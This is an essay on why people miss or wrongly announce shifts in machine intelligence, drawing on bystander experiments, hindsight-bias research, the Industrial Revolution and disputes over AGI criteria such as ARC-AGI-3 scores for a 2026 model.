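Sometimes people have good evidence and do nothing because nobody else is doing anything. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. When the students were in groups of three real participants, only three of the eight groups reported it, even after it had filled the room, according to a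 textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico. If each person had been as likely to act as the students who were alone, about 98 per cent of groups would have reported it (1 − 0.25³).

There are two possible explanations for why students stayed. Each may have suspected a fire but not wanted to look frightened, and taken the others' calm faces as a sign that they weren't worried. In that case, people recognise the danger privately and only common knowledge is missing. Alternatively, the calm faces may have persuaded each student that the smoke was harmless, so they never recognised the danger at all. Grace (2021) notes that Latané and Darley leaned towards the second explanation, and students who stayed reportedly said they thought it wasn't really smoke.

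The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of real public conflicts, in which someone intervened about 90 per cent of the time and help was most likely when the most bystanders were present. Skeptoid says the press reported these findings in 2019 as a debunking of the bystander effect. Part of the difference from the smoke experiment is that a large crowd offers more chances that someone will act, even if each person is less willing. But groups in the smoke experiment did worse than single people, so crowd size can't fully explain the difference. A likelier reason is that anyone can recognise a fight, whereas smoke from a vent might be steam. Most early evidence of a shift in intelligence is as ambiguous as the smoke.

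Eliezer Yudkowsky based his 2017 essay on the smoke experiment. He argued that smoke under a door is stronger evidence of fire than a ringing alarm, since most alarms are false, yet people who sit still in smoke will leave when an alarm rings. The alarm makes it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, so nobody risks looking foolish. He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm because people could dispute every sign short of AGI itself. Anyone who waited for an indisputable sign would wait too long.

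He argued that experts are badly placed to raise the alarm. They judge how far off a technology is by how hard their own work feels, and it will always feel hard because their job is to work on what isn't yet easy. Progress also depends on the people who know most, so someone with average knowledge can be years behind without realising it. Even the most knowledgeable people can be wrong. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

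Yudkowsky also doubted that experts had worked-out forecasts at all. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, one group put the date when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people 44 years ahead. Another group answered a similar question about every occupation, and their date was 121 years ahead. (The second group had first given dates for several particular jobs, which may have pushed their final answer back.)

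Grace agrees that embarrassment makes people less cautious, but she doubts that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, the participant sitting among actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was also ringing. When alarms do get people out, it may be because they wake those who haven't seen the fire, make a noise nobody can stand, or show that someone in authority wants the building empty.

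More importantly, Grace argues that people often act on a danger without an alarm. A few scientists were investigating damage to the ozone layer before a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported them, and bans on the gases responsible followed. Worries about genetic engineering also began with a few researchers and spread, despite opposition from colleagues, until scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss precautions. Grace expects concern about AI to grow in the same way, as evidence accumulates and a few people speak up early despite the embarrassment.

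These examples show that people can manage without an alarm, but not how often they do, because they are all dangers that people came to worry about. A danger that everybody ignored would be harder to think of. A reader of Grace's essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, commented that alarms may well be rare, but that this is bad news because people usually have no other way of creating common knowledge in time. Grace's account suggests that people could partly remedy this by building alarms, as they did for fire, and by writing the rules for an emergency long beforehand, when they can be cautious without looking scared.

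Peter McCluskey joined the debate soon afterwards with a list of 13 scenarios and probabilities that he said he wouldn't defend. For instance, he gave a 20 per cent chance that a company spending something like $100 billion on computing in one year would provide a valid alarm. In the more useful scenarios, the evidence arrives but people can't agree on what it means. AI systems might overtake people in one field after another, at a pace that nobody can measure well (15 per cent). Or a system might pass a demanding Turing test without being dangerous, and people might conclude that AI is safe (5 per cent).

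Events since 2022 have supported one part of Yudkowsky's argument, that a sign of AGI can sound decisive in advance but turn out to be arguable. He imagined sceptics pointing out, shortly before AGI arrived, that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could hold one well enough to impress many people, but they still disagreed about how close AGI was. However, the same essay treated an AI that seemed smart in conversation as an AGI already, which few people would now accept.

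Yudkowsky was less successful in predicting what people would feel able to say. He expected the public mood to change little until very near the end, with the heads of major AI research groups still writing articles against alarm. In the spring of 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and began warning about AI, and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By 2025 Altman himself was announcing that the takeoff had begun. Concern had grown through many separate events, much as Grace expected. Yudkowsky could reply that the end was already near in 2023, which nobody can yet rule out.

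### Withdrawing the word "intelligence"

People can also see what a machine has done and not count it as intelligence. AI researchers have complained for decades that others stop calling a task intelligent once a computer can do it, a pattern they call the AI effect. Chess is the usual example. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program that could beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions. Deep Blue had no general intelligence, and many people concluded that chess had been a poor test.

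People can miss a rise in machine intelligence if they keep raising the standard for it. Each time machines reach the standard, people raise it, and the machines fall short again. Renorming an IQ test hides a rise in scores in the same way.

But people were right to change their minds about chess. Yudkowsky defends such revisions with an argument about selection. If people think that twenty tasks all require general intelligence, they will be wrong about some of them. Machines will do those tasks first, because a simple, specialised method is enough. The earliest impressive achievements are therefore likely to be the ones that people had most overrated, so someone who thinks less of them afterwards is correcting a mistake.

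The defence weakens as achievements accumulate, especially when one system is responsible for many of them. A trick that works for chess does not explain how the same program can also translate a contract and find a fault in code. Yudkowsky himself saw a difference between Deep Blue and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, because AlphaGo's methods were more general. A revision is also suspect if people make it only because they now understand how the machine works. Turing's second observer withdrew the word "intelligent" for that reason, but by the same reasoning a complete account of the brain would show that people aren't intelligent either.

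Few experiments have tested the AI effect. In 2023 the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin reported that people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. This suggests people do move the boundary between humans and machines. However, the ratings were about human nature, so someone could give them and still call a machine intelligent.

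### Announcing changes that never come

People also make the opposite mistake of predicting or reporting changes that don't happen. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man could do. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot had passed the Turing test. The chatbot had posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled a third of the judges in five-minute conversations, but hardly anyone now thinks this was a turning point. The developers in METR's first trial also reported a gain that hadn't happened.

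Nobody seems to have measured whether people more often miss a real change or see one that isn't there, and the best-known experiments can't settle it. Every photograph in the tests of slow change did change, and every room in the smoke experiment filled with smoke. People could miss these changes, but Latané and Darley had no smoke-free room in which someone might have raised a false alarm. In METR's first trial, people could have either overestimated or underestimated how much time AI would save. The developers and both groups of experts all overestimated it. But this was one trial of one kind of work, at a time when there was a lot of excitement about AI.

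If big shifts are rare, false announcements could easily outnumber missed shifts even when observers are fairly good. Suppose that a real shift happens in 5 years out of 100, and that prominent commentators announce one in 80 per cent of those years and in 20 per cent of the others. They would catch four of the five real shifts and miss one, but they would also make 19 false announcements, so a listener would be right to doubt any single announcement.

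These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. A researcher could roughly count false announcements by collecting dated claims about AI and checking which came true. Missed shifts are harder to count because people who miss a shift usually leave no record of missing it.

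## What hindsight adds and how it misleads

People who miss a shift leave few records of missing it, so most accounts of missed shifts come from people looking back. Knowing how things turned out lets them describe the past in ways nobody could have at the time, but it also distorts their idea of what people could have known then.

### Descriptions that have to wait

The American philosopher Arthur Danto explained the advantage of hindsight in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965). He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything the moment it happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it down at once. In May 1618 the Chronicler would record that Protestant nobles in Prague had thrown two of the emperor's governors out of a window, and what everyone in the room was thinking. But he could not write "The Thirty Years War began in 1618", because nobody yet knew that the fighting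 would go on until 1648. Danto called sentences like this, which describe an event by referring to a later one, narrative sentences.

The Chronicler already has all the existing data, so he would gain nothing by looking harder. *What did Danto show?*, a recent paper in the philosophy of science, treats this as the real effect of such cases. More information about the present usually improves the chance of explaining an event, but in these cases it doesn't help until later events have happened.

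People living through a transition may be able to recognise it, because many descriptions of a transition don't refer to the future. Suppose a country has perfect records, and its output grew by 1 per cent a year until the end of 1799 and by 2 per cent a year after that.

| Statement | When someone could first check it |
|---|---|
| "Output grew twice as fast this year as in the 1790s." | End of 1800 |
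| "Growth has been twice the old rate for ten years." | End of 1809 |
| "1800 was the start of the industrial age." | Once there has been an industrial age, perhaps a century later |

Real growth varies from year to year, so with real data people would have to wait longer to be sure of a change. But only the last statement is a narrative sentence.

The definition of a shift in intelligence requires a lasting change, but nobody can observe on the first day that a change will last. An observer can instead make a claim about a specific period, such as "The faster growth has lasted five years", which anyone can check after five years. Danto's argument therefore delays some claims about a shift but permanently rules out few. When Sam Altman announced in 2025 that the takeoff had started, he was using a narrative sentence, since growth that soon stalled would not count as a takeoff. He could have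 checked at the time whether AI systems had improved faster in the past year than in the year before.

*What did Danto show?* also says that an explanation may have to wait because nobody has the right concept yet. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching the rocks of Cwm Idwal, a valley in Wales, for fossils. Neither noticed the scored rocks and moraines that glaciers had left all around them. Darwin later wrote that the valley showed its history as plainly as a burnt-down house. Similarly, old astronomical photographs include images of black holes taken before anyone knew what a black hole was.

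Darwin could have understood the valley in 1831 if he had known the idea of an ice age, because the glaciers had melted thousands of years earlier. Lacking a concept is a more serious obstacle to recognising a shift from inside than not knowing what will happen next. People who are unsure how long a war will last still know what to wait for, which isn't possible when they don't know that anything is missing.

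*What did Danto show?* concludes that neither reason matters much in practice. Everyone already knows that some explanations must wait and that new concepts may overturn old ones, and people usually arrive at new concepts by continuing to investigate. This seems a fair description of working scientists, but politicians and journalists call events historic on the day they happen.

### How well diplomats picked out history

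To call an event historic is in effect to predict that later historians will consider it important. *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tested how good such predictions are, using 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department exchanged with its embassies and consulates between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, the department's historians chose 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official published record of American foreign policy.

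The researchers had no direct record of how important each cable had seemed at the time, so they estimated it from how the diplomats had labelled it. Historians who knew the period gave weights to 22 kinds of label. A cable scored highly if its author had marked it secret or for the attention of the president or secretary of state, and lost points if it was routine administration.

They also built a rough version of the Ideal Chronicler, a machine-learning program that used the labels and the text of each cable. It learned from the historians' choices for 1973 to 1978 which kinds of cable tended to enter the published record. The researchers then tested both methods on the 321,654 cables from 1979, of which the historians had chosen 168. For each method, they used the cut-off that gave the best balance between picking too many cables and missing too many.

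| Method | Cables picked | Picks the historians also chose | Historians' choices missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomats' labels | 770 | 17 | 151 |
| Program | 200 | 27 | 141 |

Someone picking cables at random would be right about once in 1,900 tries. The diplomats' labels were right about once in 45 and the program about once in seven. So people at the time could partly predict which cables would matter, and a program with access to the text did better, but both missed more than four-fifths of the cables that historians later chose.

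Risi and colleagues concluded that Danto was substantively right. His argument is a point of logic, so no count of cables could confirm or refute it, but the study measures how much it matters in practice. Their figures probably understate how well people at the time judged importance. Historians print only a few of the many cables on any subject, and 83 of the program's 173 wrong picks dealt with the same subjects as its correct ones. Eight of the ten cables with the highest scores from the diplomats' labels concerned the biggest events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution. The diplomats could often recognize an important event without knowing which documents about it historians would print.

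The diplomats' labels produced 753 false alarms and 151 misses. Matthew Connelly, the historian on the team, told Scientific American that he saw "a kind of narcissism of the present". But a stricter cut-off would have produced fewer false alarms and more misses, so the ratio isn't good evidence that people exaggerate the importance of their own times.

Of the cables chosen for the published volumes, the one with the second-lowest score from the program was part of a review of a policy against hiring gay people. Its author had filed it as unclassified administration, but scholars now regard it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights. It was the only cable of its kind in the volumes for those years, so the program could not have learned from earlier choices that such a cable might matter. A method that learns from past examples of importance will be weakest when something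 becomes important for a new reason.

### When hindsight hides a break

Hindsight can also hide a change. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued that scientific revolutions become invisible soon after they happen. In a revolution, as he used the word, a field replaces its paradigm, the shared framework of theories, methods and standard problems, with a new one. Textbook writers then have to rewrite their books, and students learn the new framework from them. The new books mention earlier scientists only where their work looks like a contribution to today's problems. Readers get the impression that scientists have always worked on the same questions and have added one fact after another.

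Newton wrote that Galileo had found that the constant force of gravity makes a falling body cover a distance proportional to the square of the time. Kuhn pointed out that Galileo did not say this and rarely mentioned forces when he discussed falling bodies. Newton had credited him with answering a question that Galileo's own framework did not allow him to ask. Scientists also read later ideas into their own pasts. The chemist John Dalton left three incompatible accounts of how he came to his atomic theory. All three suggest that he was interested early on in problems about the proportions in which elements combine, but Kuhn thought these problems occurred to Dalton only along with their solutions, when his creative work was nearly complete.

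Dalton's chemistry also shows that people can have the data without drawing the conclusion that later seems obvious. By the end of the eighteenth century, chemists knew that some compounds contain fixed proportions of their ingredients by weight. But most chemists also counted salt water and glass as compounds, whose proportions can vary, so they couldn't state a general law. Dalton's theory led chemists to treat such things as mixtures, and the law then held. A modern textbook can present fixed proportions as a fact found by careful weighing without mentioning that chemists first had to change their idea of a compound.

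New norms hide a rise in IQ scores in a similar way, because they place past and present results on a present-day scale. If Flynn was right that people in 1900 reasoned mainly about concrete things, then they would score lower on a modern test because it measures an ability they had little use for. Their scores wouldn't show that they were reasoning in a different way.

Kuhn may have exaggerated how sharp the breaks were. Historians of science have since found much more continuity in how laboratories worked and how scientists trained their students. Kindi, in *Kuhn and History of Science*, argues that Kuhn's aims were philosophical and that readers are wrong to treat his book as historical evidence against cumulative progress. Kuhn's examples still establish that a textbook is poor evidence about whether a break occurred. Finding out requires reading what scientists wrote before the supposed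 break, and examining the questions they asked as well as the answers they gave.

### How outcomes change memory and judgement

Psychologists have measured how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement of the past. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) describes an experiment in which students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the passage. Others also read a final sentence that gave one of four possible outcomes as the true one. Different groups read different outcomes, so most of these sentences were false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

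Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34 per cent, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 per cent. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave a Gurkha victory 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among those who knew no result. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across different events and groups of students. In every one, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than those who knew no result, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

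The students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.8, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. So people who know the result can easily think the important evidence stood out at the time.

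Raising a probability after learning the outcome isn't always a mistake. A Gurkha victory would be some evidence that mountain warfare was harder for the British than the passage suggested. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, illustrate this with an urn holding an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Four balls are drawn, each put back before the next draw, and two are red and two blue, so blue seems to have an even chance on the fifth draw. If the fifth ball is blue, the proportion of blue balls is probably a little higher than it seemed, and so was the chance of drawing one.

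The error is clearer in Fischhoff's second experiment. New students were told an outcome but asked to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't been told, compared with 10.8 points in the first experiment. In a third experiment, students who also knew the outcome guessed how students who didn't know it had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

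Fischhoff and Beyth found a similar effect on people's memories of their own predictions. Before President Richard Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of 15 possible events on each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. After two weeks, 67 per cent of students mostly recalled giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84 per cent did so. The effect was much weaker for events they believed had not happened. Only about half of the original participants came to the second session in class, though the researchers posted questionnaires to others.

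Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful 2021 study by Chen and colleagues, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. It also lists two failures, but their descriptions are so similar that they may report the same study. In the more recent one, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference in the planned comparisons. When they pooled all the comparisons, the effect was only 0.12 standard deviations. A 2004 meta-analysis of 95 varied studies had found an average effect of about 0.39. The bias is probably real, but its size evidently depends on the people and the task.

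Hindsight bias might make people worse at learning from the past. Fischhoff argued that someone who finds the past unsurprising will see little reason to change the beliefs that failed to predict it. This is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for the bias itself. In *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence* (2025), Silverstein knew of no experiment showing that hindsight bias makes people more confident in their later judgements. The bias can also accompany real learning. According to *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a 2023 study found that people who learned the correct values for some objects misremembered their earlier guesses as closer to the truth, but also made better estimates for new objects.

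After a real shift, hindsight bias will tend to make people think that the signs were obvious and that those who missed them were foolish. People who wrongly believe that a shift has happened can also look back and find signs of it, since Fischhoff's students judged a reported outcome more likely even when the report was false. Written accounts do not necessarily correct the error. Meuer (2022) notes that the bias also occurs in texts such as Wikipedia articles.

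### The Industrial Revolution, then and later

The Industrial Revolution changed production rather than intelligence, but it is the best-known case of a lasting change in growth that leading experts at the time did not expect. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith wrote that a country might eventually become as rich as its soil, climate and position allowed, after which both wages and profits would be low. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population always tends to outgrow the food supply, so most people could not stay much above subsistence for long. David Ricardo reasoned in 1817 that a growing population would have to farm ever poorer land. Food prices would rise, employers would have to pay higher money wages to keep their workers fed, and profits would fall until nobody had a reason to invest.

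These economists all knew about machinery. Smith's most famous example is a pin factory, and Ricardo wrote that improvements in machinery repeatedly checked the fall in profits, though he thought they only delayed a stationary state. The historian E. A. Wrigley argued that the economists' theory made sense for an economy that gets nearly all its energy from the land, through food, fodder and firewood. Coal removed this dependence on land, but their theory had no place for an economy without it. Like Darwin, who once walked among moraines without recognizing them as traces of glaciers, they lacked the concept they needed to interpret what they saw.

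The phrase "industrial revolution" became familiar in English only after the historian Arnold Toynbee's lectures of 1881 and 1882, over a century after the changes he described had begun. A French diplomat had used it in a letter of 1799, the economist Adolphe Blanqui in 1837, and the socialist Friedrich Engels in 1845.

Since then, economic historians have made the change look much slower. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates of British growth that became standard, and in 1985 Nicholas Crafts revised them sharply downward. Knick Harley had already found that older measures of industrial output also exaggerated growth, and in 1992 he and Crafts defended the slower estimates. The table shows the estimated annual percentage growth in income per head.

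| Period | Deane and Cole | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 1760–1800 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.61 | 0.52 |

At 1.6 per cent a year, income doubles in about 44 years, but at 0.5 per cent it takes nearly 140.

Much of the difference arises because Crafts and Harley gave cotton and other fast-growing industries less weight than earlier historians had. Suppose cotton output grows by 8 per cent a year and everything else by 1 per cent. Total growth is 2.4 per cent if cotton makes up a fifth of the economy, but 1.35 per cent if it makes up a twentieth.

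If Crafts was right, a perfectly informed statistician in 1800 would have found that income per head had grown more slowly since 1760 than before. The economy was growing faster, but so was the population. There was therefore much less for Malthus to miss in 1798 than the name "Industrial Revolution" suggests, and people who call him blind are partly judging him by figures that historians have since abandoned.

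The period before the change also looks different now. Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors estimated that income per head grew by about 0.2 per cent a year in England between 1270 and 1700, mostly in a few bursts, and by about 0.5 per cent a year in Britain from 1700 to 1870. Income was therefore growing slowly before the change rather than stagnating, and the average growth rate roughly doubled without any single year that obviously began a new era.

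Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson disputed in 1992 that the change was so gradual. They argued that national averages hide what was new, such as the transformation of particular regions and trades and the work of women and children, which the statistics recorded badly. A weaver in Lancashire could have lived through a revolution while average income in Britain hardly changed. Both accounts can be accurate, because one describes the growth of the whole economy and the other describes how and where people worked.

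There is also good evidence that people at the time noticed more than the economists' theories suggest. Workers broke textile machines between 1811 and 1816. In 1814 Patrick Colquhoun, a London magistrate who collected economic statistics, wrote that the progress of British manufactures over the previous thirty years was cause for wonder and astonishment. Berg's earlier book on the "machinery question" describes how economists, politicians and workers argued about machines from 1815. Ricardo himself added a chapter in 1821 admitting that machines could harm workers. The historian Christine MacLeod describes how inventors became national heroes. In 1824 the prime minister chaired a meeting to raise money for a monument to James Watt, who improved the steam engine.

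Many people recognised that machines were transforming industry, and some expected this to continue. In 1830 the historian Thomas Macaulay imagined the Britain of 1930 with fifty million people, better fed, clothed and housed than the English of his day, and with machines in every house that worked on principles not yet discovered. Britain and Ireland had about 49 million people in the early 1930s. But the rapid growth of manufacturing was only part of the change. Few people before the middle of the nineteenth century seem to have concluded that income per head could also go on rising indefinitely, which the classical theories ruled out.

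### Judging people by what they had

Historians remember Macaulay's forecast because much of it came true, so it is weak evidence of foresight. The same passage wrongly predicts that people would travel only by steam, on railways that had replaced all other roads. A fair test of foresight would need a collection of predictions made before the results were known and not selected for their success. Fischhoff and Beyth could show that the students misremembered their estimates only because they had kept the original questionnaires. Anyone who wants to learn from a prediction, including one about AI, should write it down with a date and a probability.

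People also need to keep records that don't yet seem important. If the State Department had saved only what its diplomats marked as urgent, it would have thrown away the cable about hiring gay people. Risi and colleagues suggest using a program like theirs to help archivists, and estimate that a version tuned to miss less might find more than 80 per cent of the cables that historians would choose, though with many more false alarms. It also matters that records contain more than a single combined figure. Crafts and Harley could correct the estimates of British growth because figures for separate industries had survived and could be weighted differently. Flynn needed tables of results from people who had taken both the old test and the new one.

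Researchers who judge past observers can't simply decide to ignore what happened next. Fischhoff's students tried and almost completely failed. A better method is to give the evidence to people who don't know the outcome and ask what they would expect. This is hard with famous events, though researchers can sometimes remove the names and dates. People who already know the outcome can explain how things could have gone differently, which reduced the bias but didn't remove it in an experiment that Fischhoff published with Paul Slovic in 1977.

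In 2012 an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and an official to six years in prison for manslaughter, over advice they gave before an earthquake in L'Aquila that killed about 300 people. Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, suggests the court was claiming that the experts should have known more than they did. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014. The prosecutors had said their case was about false reassurance rather than a failure to predict the earthquake. That is a fairer charge, because a court can assess it by comparing what the experts told people with what they knew at the time.

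Malthus and Ricardo should also be judged by what they could have known at the time. When Malthus wrote his essay, Britain had never held a census, and in earlier centuries wages had usually fallen when the population grew quickly. He had good reason to expect that they would fall again. Ricardo is harder to excuse, because by 1817 he could have read Colquhoun's book, which described the rapid growth of manufactures and estimated the national income. But a single estimate doesn't show how fast income is growing, and even a reader who knew that cotton mills were multiplying could reasonably have thought that the food supply would eventually stop their growth.

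## Writing down in advance what would count as a shift

Dated predictions protect people from misremembering what they expected. Anyone watching for a shift in intelligence also needs to write down, with a date, what would count as one. Otherwise the shift may never reach a point where they have to say it has happened, and they can adjust the standard once they know the results.

### A gradual change has no first moment

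One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. But anyone who accepts both statements must conclude that a million grains aren't a heap either. Philosophers call this the sorites problem. They disagree about which step is wrong, but few conclude that there are no heaps.

A series of AI models can create the same problem. If each is only slightly better than the last, no single release will seem like the first generally intelligent one. Someone looking for that release may still not have found it when the newest model is far more capable than the first.

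The practical solution is to draw a line, say at 10,000 grains. The line is arbitrary, because 9,999 grains look just the same, but everyone who counts will get the same answer. This works only if people draw the line before they count. Otherwise, someone who has counted 12,000 grains and wants to call them a heap will set the minimum at 10,000, and someone who doesn't will set it at 15,000.

### How definitions move

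People often stop saying that a task requires intelligence once machines have mastered it, and Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* observes that definitions of AGI keep shifting in the same way. But definitions can also become easier to satisfy.

In March 2026 the economics blogger Noah Smith argued in *Superintelligence is already here, today*, on his blog Noahpinion, that superintelligence had already arrived. Computers have long had advantages in speed and memory, but people stopped calling these intelligence because they were so narrow. Smith thinks language models have now supplied most of what was missing, such as language and pattern recognition. The combination can read an entire scientific literature in minutes and be expert in every subject at once, which no human can do. It is still worse than people at some things, but people have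 worse working memories than chimpanzees and are still considered intelligent.

A reader can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion, because definitions of superintelligence differ. Smith counts a machine as superintelligent if it combines roughly human-level language and reasoning with other abilities far beyond any person's. Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform large groups of experts at virtually every cognitive task. Smith suspects that AI may never be much better than people at judgement or conversation. His definition suits his main worry, that machines could take control of the planet without being better at everything. But he proposed it when he already knew what AI could do, so meeting it doesn't mean that AI has reached a standard set in advance.

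In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, reply to an essay in *Nature* which claimed that AGI already existed. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and object that others have weakened it to mean high benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of paid work. The older meaning is more demanding, but it isn't a criterion either. It doesn't specify how robust or flexible a system must be, so a critic who relies on it can always ask for more.

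Company leaders have used even looser criteria for AGI. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, told an interviewer that AGI already existed, by which he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Huang again announced that AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he gave no definition this time. Without one, nobody could say what Astra had done that the hypothetical app-building agent had not.

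At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). He was forecasting a narrative sentence that others would later write. He could have made the forecast testable by saying who would look back and what they would look for.

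### A score on a fixed test

The simplest criterion is a threshold on a fixed measure, such as 90 per cent on a particular test. Anyone can check it, but whoever writes it has to specify much more than the number.

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. On 3 September, OpenAI claimed in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model "saturates" the benchmark, with a score of 99.9 per cent.

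ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only its own written notes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. The table shows the scores at three settings for how much the model reasons.

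| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra would pass a threshold of 90 per cent with one harness and fall well short of it with the other. In a footnote, OpenAI says its setup changes two settings to match real-world use and doesn't target this benchmark specifically. OpenAI and ARC Prize had disagreed about settings before, when OpenAI published a higher score for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In reply, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. This rule is sensible, but it would have been more useful if it had been set before the score was published. OpenAI also revised five of its published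 figures after Astra's launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A good criterion therefore specifies the test conditions and whose measurement counts.

ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. It says its position has not changed, because it made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike many problems outside a test. ARC Prize still treats success as necessary, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which Astra has not yet done. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, also called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and he expected the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

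Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize thought that even an AI that solved a game might need far more moves than a person. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize described its expectation only after seeing this result, but the admission is credible because hindsight bias usually makes people claim that they saw a result coming. The move counts are better evidence of an unexpected advance than the score of 99.9 per cent, because they contradict a specific belief about what AI would find hard.

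Fixed tests also run out of room for higher scores. With the Provider Adapter harness, ARC-AGI-3 nearly did so within a few months.

### A list of milestones

A list of milestones covers more abilities than a single test, and a trick that works for one item is unlikely to work for them all. In December 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, listed ten tasks for a bet on whether AI could do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. After Huang's announcement, Marcus estimated that Astra might satisfy one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). The list, the pass mark and the deadline were all published before Astra existed, though others may dispute his estimate or the choice of tasks.

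AI researchers have also suggested milestones. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with the 25 people who agreed, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers asked which milestones might indicate that AI was rapidly speeding up AI research, and often what evidence would change the person's mind. Twenty-two of the interviews covered these questions.

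| Milestone | Times named | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding ability | 8 | AI writes 10,000 lines of code, all correct |
| Existence proofs | 5 | AI trains a model of 7 billion parameters with very little human help |
| Growth in productivity | 3 | Companies no longer need human researchers |
| Uplift | 3 | AI makes researchers ten times as productive |
| Internal use only | 2 | Companies keep their best models to themselves to speed up their research |

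These counts show roughly what came to the interviewees' minds. The interviewees weren't a random sample, and one author categorized the answers without a second person checking them. The table also combines signs people expected with evidence that would change their minds, which can be quite different. A researcher already sure that AI will automate research may expect it to write flawless code first, and would learn little from seeing it do so.

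Some of the milestones would make poor criteria. By the time companies no longer needed human researchers, the shift would already be far advanced. Outsiders also may not know what models a company is using internally. Half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected companies to reserve models that could do AI research for internal use.

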